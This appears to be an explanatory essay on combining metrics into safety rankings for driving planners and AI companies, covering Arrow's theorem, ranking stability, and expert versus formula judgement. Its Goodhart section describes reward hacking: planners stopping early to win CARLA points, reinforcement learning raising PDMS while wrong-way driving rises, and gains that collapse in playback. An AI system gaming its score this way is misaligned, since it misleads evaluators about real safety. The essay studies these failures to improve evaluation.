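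Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rank order alone, so it does not show that every ranking from several metrics is arbitrary. An average on a fixed common scale also uses the size of the differences. If B's progress fell from 0.85 to 0.75, B would still be second on progress, and every metric would rank the planners as before. But with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B's score would fall from 0.920 to 0.890, below A's 0.895. Arrow's third condition forbids that change in the ranking, though it seems a sensible response to slower driving. Fixed scales avoid both circular rankings and rank reversal, but they require someone to decide how much of one metric makes up for a loss on another, which Arrow's framework was designed to avoid.

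Researchers have applied the theorem to AI benchmarks for several years. In 2024 Zhang and Hardt treated the tasks in a benchmark as voters and described a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the tasks disagree, the more easily small changes alter the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns in the rankings, any one of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent order and that adding a system doesn't reorder the others. For two of the patterns, the guarantee also requires an odd number of metrics.

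- Single-peaked: the systems can stand in a line such that, for every metric, they get worse with distance from the best one in either direction. A, B and C fit this pattern in that order, with A best on collisions and comfort and C best on progress.
- Group-separable: any set of three or more systems splits into two groups, and every metric puts one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
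- Near-agreement: any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems.

Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics checked from HELM MMLU, 46.5 per cent had at least one pattern that held in all 57 subjects. Four of the six metrics were slightly different measures of accuracy, and sets made up only of these were single-peaked in every subject in 99 per cent of cases. For sets that included speed or length, the figure was 33 per cent.

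The count of 51 subjects makes circles seem more common than they are, because it includes every subject in which a search found at least one. Across nearly 200,000 cases, majority voting gave a consistent order 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. But many of those cases combined near-identical accuracy metrics. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, the figure was 81 per cent. A safety ranking is more like this last case, because the dispute is usually about metrics that conflict, such as collisions and progress.

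When majority voting gives no complete order, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting whatever order there is. If one system beats every other, the report can name it as the winner. Otherwise, it can give the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a full order, another 21 gave a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. This approach resembles the partial rankings that supporters of safety limits prefer, but it counts wins instead of requiring dominance.

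### How well published rankings hold up

Several benchmark designers have recalculated their rankings with other weights. The top and bottom places usually hold, while systems with similar scores swap.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried two other weightings for their shop benchmark, one that doubled the weight on reliability and one that counted only business results. The top four models and the last kept their places both times. Fifth and sixth swapped when reliability counted for more. Liu and Ren found the same top four and bottom two under every rule they tried for combining their components, but the order within the top three changed, and so did fifth and sixth place. They decline to name a winner, because the top three are also too close to separate statistically.

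The shop ranking is more secure than two alternative weightings can show. All seven models tie on continuity. On both business and reliability, each of the top four is ahead of every model below it, and the fifth and sixth are ahead of the last. No weights could therefore change any place except fifth and sixth, so the designers' choice of weights hardly mattered.

The comparison with people is much less secure. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that human experts scored 0.708 overall and the best model 0.700. The experts did worse on business results (0.599 to 0.614) but better on reliability (0.944 to 0.852). If the weight on reliability fell from 0.20 to below about 0.13, and the difference were added to the weight on business results, the best model would score higher than the experts. The published check covers only the order of the models, so it doesn't detect this reversal.

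The choice of which sessions to count can matter more than the weights. Fernandez and colleagues ran four models through ten experiments and scored whether each model finished, how accurate it was, and whether its answers showed patterns typical of people. Averaged over all sessions, the models ranked in the same order under four sets of weights, including one that counted only the human patterns. But many sessions ended too early to give much evidence about behaviour. When the researchers counted only sessions with enough data, one model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and the order of the bottom three changed, though the same model still came first.

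The ranking also depends on which test questions are used. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of exam questions and recalculated the majority rankings on accuracy, speed and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87 per cent of samples on average, but the whole order stayed the same in only 76 per cent.

None of these is a safety ranking. The nearest cases are the driving scores in *nuReasoning* and the AI Safety Index. Both fit the same pattern, in which the top of the ranking is secure but entries with close scores can swap places.

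Stable rankings elsewhere are weak evidence that a ranking of planners would be stable. A model that runs a shop well tends to do well on both profits and reliability, so changing their weights makes little difference to the ranking. But a planner can often make more progress by accepting more risk, and then the winner depends on the weights, as it does for A, B and C. Designers of safety rankings therefore have more reason than most to check whether the ranking changes when the weights do, and they should vary the scales too.

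A proof can replace some of this testing. In the scoring system of You and colleagues, a model that drives well but ignores every instruction can earn at most one point out of 100. They prove that changing this limit changes any score by no more than the same amount. Raising it from one point to three, for example, could never reverse a gap of more than two points between two models.

With a plain weighted average, designers can calculate the exact weights at which the order changes and publish them with the ranking. For the three planners, with the original sub-scores and the weight on collisions held at 0.5, B comes first only if the weight on progress is between about 0.18 and 0.30. A comes first below that range and C above it. Readers who would weight progress differently can see which planner would come first.

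## Does the score still track safe behaviour once systems are tuned to it?

Recalculating a ranking with other weights shows how stable the ranking is as long as the planners stay the same. But developers know the formula and change their planners to score higher. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975.

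Zhu and colleagues explain why this can happen to driving scores. A score may separate good planners from bad ones based on the paths they produce today, but tuning a planner to the score changes its paths, and the score may be a poor measure of the new ones. Calling this a "law" overstates it, though, because some tuned planners do drive better.

### How stopping early won points in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Version 2.0, now replaced, tested planners on routes of roughly 10 km with about 100 staged hazards each, such as roadworks blocking a lane. The score for a route was the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty started at 1 and each infraction multiplied it by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A planner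 that finished the route but hit two cars therefore scored 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this rule rewards. Suppose infractions come at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies the penalty by I. A planner that drives a fraction x of a route L kilometres long then has an expected score of

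100 · x · I^(xL)

Driving further raises x but shrinks the penalty factor. The slope of this curve is 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I), which is zero at

x = −1 / (L ln I)

Driving further raises the score up to that point and lowers it afterwards. For their own planner, TransFuser++, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43, equivalent to about 1.65 collisions with vehicles per kilometre. The best x is 0.115, so the planner scores highest if it stops after about 1.2 km and leaves the other nine kilometres undriven.

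Driving a second kilometre doubles the distance but multiplies the penalty factor by 0.43, so the score falls to 2 × 0.43 = 0.86 of its value after the first.

Because their estimates were rough, the researchers set the planner to stop after 1.5 km. They tested it with and without this limit on CARLA's 20 validation routes, averaging three runs of each. Without the limit, it completed 68.5 per cent of the route on average and scored 0.96 out of 100. With the limit, it completed 11.5 per cent and scored 5.10, more than five times as high, although it was no better at driving.

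The rule could also rank a worse planner first. A planner that commits half as many infractions per kilometre as the original and drives the whole 10.3 km scores 1.3 by the same formula, while the original scores 4.2 by stopping after 1.2 km.

If every planner stops where its score is highest, the score is still informative about safety. The highest score a planner can reach is about 36.8 / (−L ln I), so halving its infraction rate doubles that maximum. The ranking would then put the planners with the lowest infraction rates first, but it would depend on the first few kilometres of driving and on whether each team had calculated where to stop.

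Zimmerlin and colleagues note that none of the good entries on the official test completed more than about 18 per cent of the route. They conclude that these entries all stopped early, on purpose or in effect. Low completion alone can't show whether a planner stopped on purpose, because one that gets stuck after a crash also stops early.

The formula caused this problem only because the routes were long. Stopping raises the score only if I is below e^(−1/L), which is 0.907 on a 10.3 km route and corresponds to about two collisions with vehicles over the whole route. On Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes about 150 metres long, stopping could not raise the score under the same formula, because every route ended well before 1.2 km. TransFuser++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive.

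### The repair and what it cost

CARLA's organisers acknowledged the problem when they announced version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. They said participants had worked out that the best approach was to end the simulation partway through the route, and they advised against comparing scores from the two versions. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product of factors with

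penalty = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient for how serious that type is. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, give coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object.

If the weighted infractions add up to k per kilometre on a route of L kilometres, the score after a fraction x of the route is 100x / (1 + kxL). Its slope is 100 / (1 + kxL)², which is positive, so driving further always raises the score.

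Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, the normalised driving score, which multiplies route completion by I, the penalty per kilometre, instead of by the total penalty. This score, 100 · x · I, also rises all the way to the end of the route. The table applies all three rules to a planner that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre and commits no other infractions.

| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
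|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 km | 3.6 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 7.2 | 20.9 |
| 10.3 km | 0.02 | 7.7 | 43.0 |

Both repairs assume that infractions grow in proportion to distance, so a planner that could predict where it would fail might still gain by stopping first. Under version 2.1, a planner that stops halfway through the route without an infraction scores 50. Finishing the route with two collisions would score 100 / 2.4, or about 42.

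Under the new penalty in version 2.1, each further collision also removes a smaller share of the remaining score. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 59, a drop of 41 per cent, and the eleventh lowers it from 12.5 to 11.5, a drop of 8 per cent. Under version 2.0, every such collision removed 40 per cent of the remaining score.

This could encourage reckless driving in planners that already crash often. Suppose a planner has covered half the route and hit ten vehicles. Under version 2.1, an eleventh collision raises its score if it lets the planner cover another 4.4 per cent of the route. Under version 2.0, the planner would have had to cover another 33 per cent.

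Current planners do crash this often. When Koran and colleagues ran TransFuser++ on the validation routes with the new penalty and without early stopping, it averaged about eight collisions per route, completed 39 per cent of the distance and scored 4.4.

Their results also suggest that the new score follows driving quality more closely. They gave the planner an extra input that estimates the risk of a collision, then trained it a little more. It drove further, had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre (1.61 instead of 1.65) and scored 5.1. A version trained from scratch with the same input had even fewer collisions and completed more of the route, but scored only 4.9 because it committed more infractions of other kinds. A reader who cares mostly about collisions could prefer this version despite its lower score.

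The normalised score falls very little after a single serious failure on a long route. A planner that hits one pedestrian in an otherwise perfect 10.3 km would score 50 under either official version but about 94 under the normalised score with the original factors. Zimmerlin and colleagues used harsher factors in their own tests, cutting the pedestrian factor from 0.5 to 0.1, but the planner would still score 80.

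Researchers kept using the normalised score after CARLA changed its official score. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports the normalised score on the long validation routes and the official driving score on shorter ones. Its planner, which receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, got a normalised score of 28.6, compared with 4.9 for TransFuser++ and 61.6 for the rule-based planner that both had learned from. Anyone comparing CARLA results on the long routes therefore has to check which of three scores a paper reports.

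### Driving the wrong way for free

Stopping early was a deliberate choice by people who had studied the formula, but training can find such weaknesses without anyone looking for them. Many planners first learn by imitation, copying recorded human drivers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which they propose paths, receive a score for each and adjust to score higher. Zhu and colleagues studied planners trained in both stages, several of them with PDMS as the reward.

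The researchers looked for "blind spots", meaning changes in driving that barely affect the score. The simplest kind is behaviour that the formula omits. PDMS, for example, gives no weight to driving direction, so a car loses no points for driving in the oncoming lane.

To test this, the researchers took paths that followed the planned route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept only pairs of original and shifted paths in which both avoided at-fault collisions and stayed on the road, progress was nearly equal, and the results for near misses and comfort were identical. That left 42 pairs from 37 difficult scenes. The shifted paths went the wrong way for 8.80 metres on average, but the mean PDMS changed by only 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. If driving direction had been a gate, the mean would have fallen by 0.797.

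These pairs show what behaviour PDMS misses, but not whether tuned planners drive that way. Zhu and colleagues examined this by comparing released planners before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter, in the last column, adds up how abruptly a planned path changes direction.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
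| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B gained 0.042 on PDMS but drove the wrong way more often and kept to its lane less well. The larger ReCogDrive-8B changed in the same way, but by less. Qwen-Drive's score for driving direction fell slightly, which could be due to chance.

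In NoRD, the score and most of the other measurements improved together. NoRD started with the lowest score, so training could fix ordinary mistakes that hurt it on every measure. Driving direction could get worse under PDMS, but it did not have to.

The gains on PDMS also reflected some real improvement. On 450 difficult scenes, reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score for staying on the road from 0.827 to 0.907, while its driving-direction score fell from 0.984 to 0.956. Some people would accept that trade-off, but they couldn't see it from PDMS alone.

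Even a sub-score can mislead. NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091 although its planned paths became slower and shorter. PDMS records zero progress when a planner fails a gate, and NoRD passed the gates in 92.3 per cent of scenes after training, up from 81.7 per cent. Its average progress in the scenes it passed hardly changed. The rise therefore reflects fewer serious failures, but a reader would reasonably think the car had travelled further.

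### Pass marks and smoothed plans

A score can also miss poor driving because of where its pass marks are set. PDMS's comfort check is so lenient that planners failed it in only 410 of 291,504 tests, or 0.14 per cent. One of the check's six limits, on sideways acceleration, can't affect the result because that value is always zero in the simulator's simplified car model.

This leaves many different paths with the same score. DiffusionDriveV2 generates 800 candidate paths per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes more than one shared the highest PDMS. On average about 147 paths were tied, some with gentle bends and others with sharp ones. A developer who picks the path with the highest score has no reason to prefer a gentle one.

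Zhu and colleagues found a related effect in nuPlan. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score of the planner Plan-R1 from 0.855 to 0.889. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, but its comfort score hardly changed. This seems a minor fault, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³ and a passenger may not notice the difference.

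The researchers tried replacing the comfort pass mark with each of three graded scores, and DiffusionDriveV2 stayed ahead of its predecessor, DiffusionDrive, under all of them. The strictest score cut its lead by about a third on one set of scenes and a quarter on another.

The benchmark also smooths a plan before scoring it. A simulated controller steers a simplified car along the planned path, and PDMS scores the car's motion, not the path. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² on average, but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. In one scene, a visibly wavering plan from DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.979, higher than the human driver's path at 0.878.

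To test how much jitter affects the score, Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDriveV2's plans. The smoothing removed 70 to 74 per cent of the jitter and changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01.

Whether this is a fault depends on the vehicle. If a real car has a similar controller, the wavering never reaches the wheels and passengers are unaffected. Zhu and colleagues accept that the benchmark hasn't failed when a planner and controller work well together. But the score then measures the planner and controller together, and the planner may behave differently with another controller.

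### Gains that turned into losses

PDMS normally scores a single plan, but a real planner makes a new one several times a second, starting from wherever the last one took the car. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that redraws the camera images as the car moves. The planners made a new plan every half second in 288 four-second scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones.

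They ran every scene twice. In one run, the usual controller steered the simulated car along each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly where the plan placed it half a second later. Each planner began both runs with the same first plan, and the traffic and scoring rules were also the same.

| Planner | PDMS with the controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
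| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four planners when the controller was steering, but with playback it improved only NoRD and made the other three much worse. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 after reinforcement learning with the controller, but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

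Qwen-Drive's plans give some idea of what went wrong. In an earlier playback run, 83 per cent of the tuned planner's plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, by 2.2 m/s on average. In 196 scenes every new plan raised the speed in this way, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. In one of those 196 scenes, the car sped up from about 5 to 17 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

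The problem built up as the planner reacted to the results of its own earlier plans, so a test of a single plan can't detect it. When the tuned planner had to follow its first plan to the end, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only 0.005.

These results don't show that tuned planners are more dangerous on real roads. A real car has a controller and can't jump to its planned position, so playback is the less realistic of the two tests. The scenes were also short and unusually difficult. Other vehicles didn't react in the main comparison, though Qwen-Drive also did badly in earlier playback tests with reacting traffic. Reinforcement learning may have exploited the controller's smoothing, but Zhu and colleagues haven't shown this, and other explanations are possible.

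Still, the same planners' scores under the same formula rose or fell a great deal depending on the simulator's controller, which is not part of the formula. A company that uses PDMS to choose between two planners would need to repeat the comparison with its own controller.

### Which faults a better formula could fix

Some of these problems are specific to particular formulas, and designers have already fixed several. CARLA changed its penalty, and EPDMS added terms for driving direction and lane keeping.

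TOAD improves plans while the car is driving by searching for paths with a higher predicted score, without changing the planner's training. Its results offer some evidence that including driving direction in the target score keeps search from making it worse. When the target was PDMS, one round of search raised the top-scoring path's actual PDMS by 0.008 on the difficult scenes, but lowered its driving-direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. When another version of TOAD included driving direction in the target, search raised that score slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the change of target may not explain the whole difference.

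Even with a longer formula, some sub-scores can fall while the total rises. When Zhu and colleagues rescored ReCogDrive-2B's existing paths with EPDMS, the total still rose from 0.834 to 0.854, even though lane keeping now counted. The designers chose a weighted average, which lets gains elsewhere offset a loss in lane keeping. The formula is working as designed, so anyone who objects should ask for a higher weight or a gate.

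Other faults would affect any fixed target. Designers can include only the behaviour they have thought of and know how to measure, and training can change any other behaviour without lowering the reward. Each repair fixes a weakness that somebody has already found. The simulator's controller, the choice of scenes and the length of the test also affect the score, so a planner can become tuned to those too.

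A second test that developers haven't tuned to can reveal the problem. Under EPDMS's two-stage test, for which the planners had to produce new paths, the gains of both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive disappeared. Their totals changed by between −0.008 and +0.003, too little to distinguish from chance, and their plans became much less consistent from one moment to the next. NoRD kept a clear gain of 0.079. But a second test works as a check only while developers aren't tuning to it, and they now tune to EPDMS too.

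Publishing the separate measurements also helps readers spot misleading scores, such as that of a leading CARLA entry that had completed 12 per cent of its route. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the raw quantities behind pass-or-fail results, describing planned and executed motion, and repeating these checks whenever the formula changes.

Gates and safety minimums are just as vulnerable to tuning as weights. Tuning a planner to pass a collision limit does not reward improvement in anything the limits leave out, and the wrong-way paths passed both of PDMS's gates.

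### Would a learned or human judge do better?

Advocates of expert balancing might say both cases support their view, because someone watching the simulation would notice a car that parks after a kilometre or drives in the oncoming lane without being told to look for it.

However, human ratings are hard to use directly as a training target, because reinforcement learning needs far too many of them. A person who spent ten seconds rating each of DiffusionDriveV2's 800 candidates for one scene would need more than two hours. A developer would more likely collect some human ratings and train a model to predict the rest.

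That model could learn things its designers never wrote down, such as raters' unease when a car passes too close to a cyclist, but once trained, it is also a fixed target. It would have learned from ratings of ordinary paths, and tuning systems to its scores would then produce unusual paths on which nobody had checked the model. Zhu and colleagues' argument about formulas also applies here, and developers can't find a learned judge's omissions by reading it, as they could with a one-line formula.

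TOAD already guides its search with a kind of learned judge, a model that predicts a path's sub-scores without running the simulator. Because this model was trained to predict PDMS, it does not account for driving direction either. A model trained on human ratings would avoid that gap if the raters penalised wrong-way driving, but it would also miss whatever the raters overlooked. If they watched only the simulated car, for example, they would miss the wavering plans, as PDMS does.

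Rewarding similarity to human driving doesn't solve the problem either. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying close to the human driver's path. This may be part of why its driving direction and lane keeping declined less than ReCogDrive-2B's. Yet in playback it lost more than any of the others. A recorded path shows what a person did from one starting position, but gives little information about how to recover after the planner has taken the car elsewhere.

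Limiting how far a planner can go to raise its score may help with any kind of judge. After ten rounds of search, the path with the highest predicted score had a driving-direction score of 0.906. The path TOAD used had 0.931, because TOAD penalises discomfort and straying from the planner's original proposals. NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of paths based on human driving. Both planners kept their gains with the controller and with playback, but Zhu and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether these limits were the reason.

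Human judges have a clearer advantage when there are few systems to assess and they can change what they look for. Companies can still tune themselves to the AI Safety Index, because its indicators are public and change little between editions. For example, a company could write a whistleblowing policy mainly to improve its grade. The panel could judge Meta on more than its written policy only because evidence of the company's conduct had become public. A company that hid its conduct better might have received a higher grade.

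## Do experts judge better than a fixed rule?

A panel that notices new kinds of evidence still has to combine them into a verdict. Psychologists have studied that step for over seventy years, mostly by giving an expert and a formula the same facts about a person and checking which better predicted what the person did. The formula has usually predicted at least as well as the expert.

### The studies

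The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the early comparisons of experts and formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, someone reads the file and forms a judgement, whereas statistical prediction uses a formula or table to turn the facts into a forecast, with no room for discretion. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict he was about what qualified, of outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

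*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The gap remained when the judges were more experienced, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. In many studies, though, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the formula's main advantage was that it cost less.

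Hiring and university admissions are closer to the problem of ranking planners, because a selector has several scores for each candidate and needs one order. *Mechanical versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies and measured accuracy by correlation, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for job performance was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for people. For students' grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for people. People who combined the scores in their heads were less accurate than the formulas, even though they often knew the job and the organisation well.

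Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), comparing judges with several simple formulas, including one that put every measurement on a common scale and weighted them equally. Three of his comparisons show the pattern, again as correlations with the actual outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
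|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The fitted weights come from one part of the data and the correlations from another, so chance patterns in the first part don't inflate the correlations. Equal weights do better than fitted weights in two of the three rows, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its random variation.

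### Why rules win

The most revealing formula is the one that imitates the judges. Researchers fitted it to the judges' own predictions, without using data on what happened to anyone. It used no information that the judges lacked, yet it predicted outcomes better than they did.

The usual explanation is that people weigh the same facts differently from case to case, because they get tired or because the last file affects how they read the next one. The formula applies a judge's average weights every time. Suppose the formula's predictions correlate 0.50 with the outcome, and the judge's actual predictions correlate 0.66 with the formula's and otherwise vary at random. The judge's predictions then correlate 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33 with the outcome, which would account for the whole gap in the table's second row.

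This is less of a problem for a panel than for a single expert. If seven judges shared those average weights and their random errors were independent, their average prediction would correlate 0.92 with the score those weights give, and 0.46 with the outcome. Most of the studies compared a formula with individual judges, so they overstate a formula's advantage over a panel whose grades are averaged, as in the AI Safety Index.

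Dawes's result for equal weights supports choosing a benchmark's weights by hand only if the measurements rise and fall together. Suppose two metrics are on the same scale, and one total weights them equally while another weights the first twice as much. If the metrics have a correlation of 0.5, the two totals correlate 0.98, and the choice of weights hardly matters. If the metrics have a correlation of −0.8, the totals correlate only 0.71. Students with good grades tend to have good test scores too, but planners often trade safety for progress, so careless weights can seriously distort their ranking.

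### The broken leg

Meehl described one kind of case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's habits to predict that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

To justify overruling a formula, a fact has to be rare, well established and plainly decisive, and people who are allowed to overrule one tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur. EPDMS makes a similar exception automatically by exempting the planner from checks that the human driver failed. If the driver crossed a red light because a police officer waved the traffic through, the planner loses no points for crossing it too, even though the scoring software has no information about the officer.

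Decisive facts that a formula leaves out seem more likely to arise in releases of AI models and self-driving software than in university admissions, because the systems change quickly and there are few earlier cases. This supports some expert review, but not letting experts reweigh everything in every case, which the studies found they did worst.

### No outcome to predict

All these studies could check predictions against an outcome, such as students' grades or whether parolees reoffended, so researchers could tell who had predicted better. An overall safety ranking often has no comparable outcome. Nobody will observe a company's true score for governance. Whether planner B's 15 extra points of progress were worth 20 more collisions is a question of values, which an accurate forecast wouldn't answer.

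Even when outcomes exist, they may be too rare for experts to learn from. Daniel Kahneman had spent years documenting the failures of expert intuition, and Gary Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that it can be trusted only when the situation contains regular cues and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. A board approving driving software gets useful feedback on minor crashes long before it gets any on deaths. A reviewer who grades plans for controlling AI systems beyond human ability has had no feedback on whether such plans work.

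The missing outcome also weakens the case for the formula. Kuncel and colleagues could compare formulas with later performance, but nobody fitted PDMS's weights to crashes on real roads. Meehl's evidence therefore doesn't show that PDMS predicts safety better than a panel would.

The argument from consistency applies here too. A panel that gives the same evidence a B in March and a D in June must have been wrong at least once. Organisers could test for this by mixing a few old files, with the names removed, into a new round of grading. Passing would show only that the panel is consistent, and even a perfectly consistent formula can leave out something vital.

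Some parts of a safety ranking predict outcomes that can be measured, such as how often a planner will crash in a given city. The research applies directly to these predictions, and a company that lets its managers adjust a statistical forecast by intuition should have to show that the adjustments improve it.

### Who should do what

Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which facts matter, knowing whether a higher or lower value is better, and putting a value on things that no instrument can measure, but bad at combining many such values. He therefore proposed that people should choose and measure the variables and a rule should add them up.

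This supports neither extreme position on safety rankings. A driving benchmark leaves almost all measurement to code, which can detect that a car left the middle of its lane but not why. When an expert panel reads the evidence and then chooses a grade, its members combine the facts in their heads, which is the step that people did badly. Under Dawes's scheme, experts would grade each indicator separately, and a formula would combine the grades into a total.

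One example is the driving rulebook that matched people's choices about as well as fitted models did. People supplied the rules and their order, and a simple procedure applied them.

### Where EPDMS and people disagree

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for driving scenes where a fixed formula gives the wrong answer. They first scored the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's recordings, who averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. On the test scenes, the drivers were close to perfect at avoiding collisions and near misses and at staying on the road, but averaged only 0.87 on both progress and lane keeping.

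The drivers often had good reasons for driving in ways that EPDMS penalises. EPDMS fails a car on lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the middle of its lane for more than two seconds, which can happen while passing a stopped van. Suppose the human driver passes the van, covers 95 per cent of the reference distance and fails lane keeping, while another path stays behind the van in the middle of the lane and covers 65 per cent. If both are perfect otherwise, the human scores 13.75/16, or 0.86, and the path behind the van scores 14.25/16, or 0.89. With these weights, passing the van scores higher only if it adds more than 40 percentage points of the reference distance.

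Song and colleagues built a test set of 1,166 pairs, each containing the human driver's path and an alternative. In 663 pairs, one path kept to its lane better and the other made more progress. The annotator preferred the human path in 608 of them, or 92 per cent. In the other 503, the only difference was that the human path made less progress, and the annotator preferred it in 304, or 60 per cent.

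EPDMS matched the annotator's choice in 41.4 per cent of all pairs, which is worse than chance. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. When two paths differ only in progress, EPDMS always scores the faster one higher, so it could not match the annotator in the 304 pairs where the annotator chose the slower human path. It matched in the other 199 pairs of this kind. The overall figure therefore implies that it matched in about 284 (43 per cent) of the 663 pairs that set lane keeping against progress.

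The comparison also seems to leave out the exemption for human drivers. The drivers' published sub-scores give a total of 0.90 only if they lose marks for failed checks, and exempting them from every pass-or-fail check would raise it to about 0.96. With the exemption, if a driver failed lane keeping, the alternative path would not lose marks for it either, and the human path would score higher because of its progress. Official EPDMS scoring would therefore match the annotator's choice about the van, and probably in many similar pairs. It would still rank the faster path higher in every pair that differs only in progress.

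The pairs that differ only in progress are the stronger evidence against the formula. A person may slow down because a pedestrian looks ready to step out, and EPDMS gives the slower path a lower score. Changing the weights would not fix this, because any positive weight on progress favours the faster path when everything else is equal. The formula would need another measurement, or someone would have to look at the scene.

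None of this shows how often people and EPDMS disagree in ordinary driving. Song and colleagues picked scenes where the human driver had a low score for lane keeping or progress, then discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. One of the paper's authors, who had more than five years of research experience in the field, labelled the whole test set. There was no second annotator, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Each pair also includes a human path, whereas a contest compares two planners' paths.

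### Training a model to judge

The researchers then trained an AI model to choose between paths using camera images, a map, and the car's speed, acceleration and sub-scores for lane keeping and progress. It agreed with the annotator in 76.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without extra training and 64.8 per cent for a conventional image classifier trained on the same kind of pairs.

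Always choosing the human driver's path would have matched the annotator in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2 per cent. The trained judge matched the annotator in 76 per cent. It didn't know which path was the human's, which made the rule's figure harder to match, but its score is less impressive given how often the annotator preferred the human's path.

The judge was also inconsistent, as Meehl's successors would expect a person to be. When Song and colleagues swapped the order in which it saw the two paths, it changed its choice in about 18 per cent of pairs, whereas a fixed formula would choose the same path in either order.

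GPT-5 did much better once it had instructions based on the annotator's written guidelines, agreeing with the annotator in 82 per cent of the progress-only pairs. Always choosing the human path would give 60 per cent agreement. Much of the expert's judgement in those scenes could evidently be written down. Dawes would have recommended writing down the judgement first, then applying it the same way every time.

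### Letting a model choose the rules

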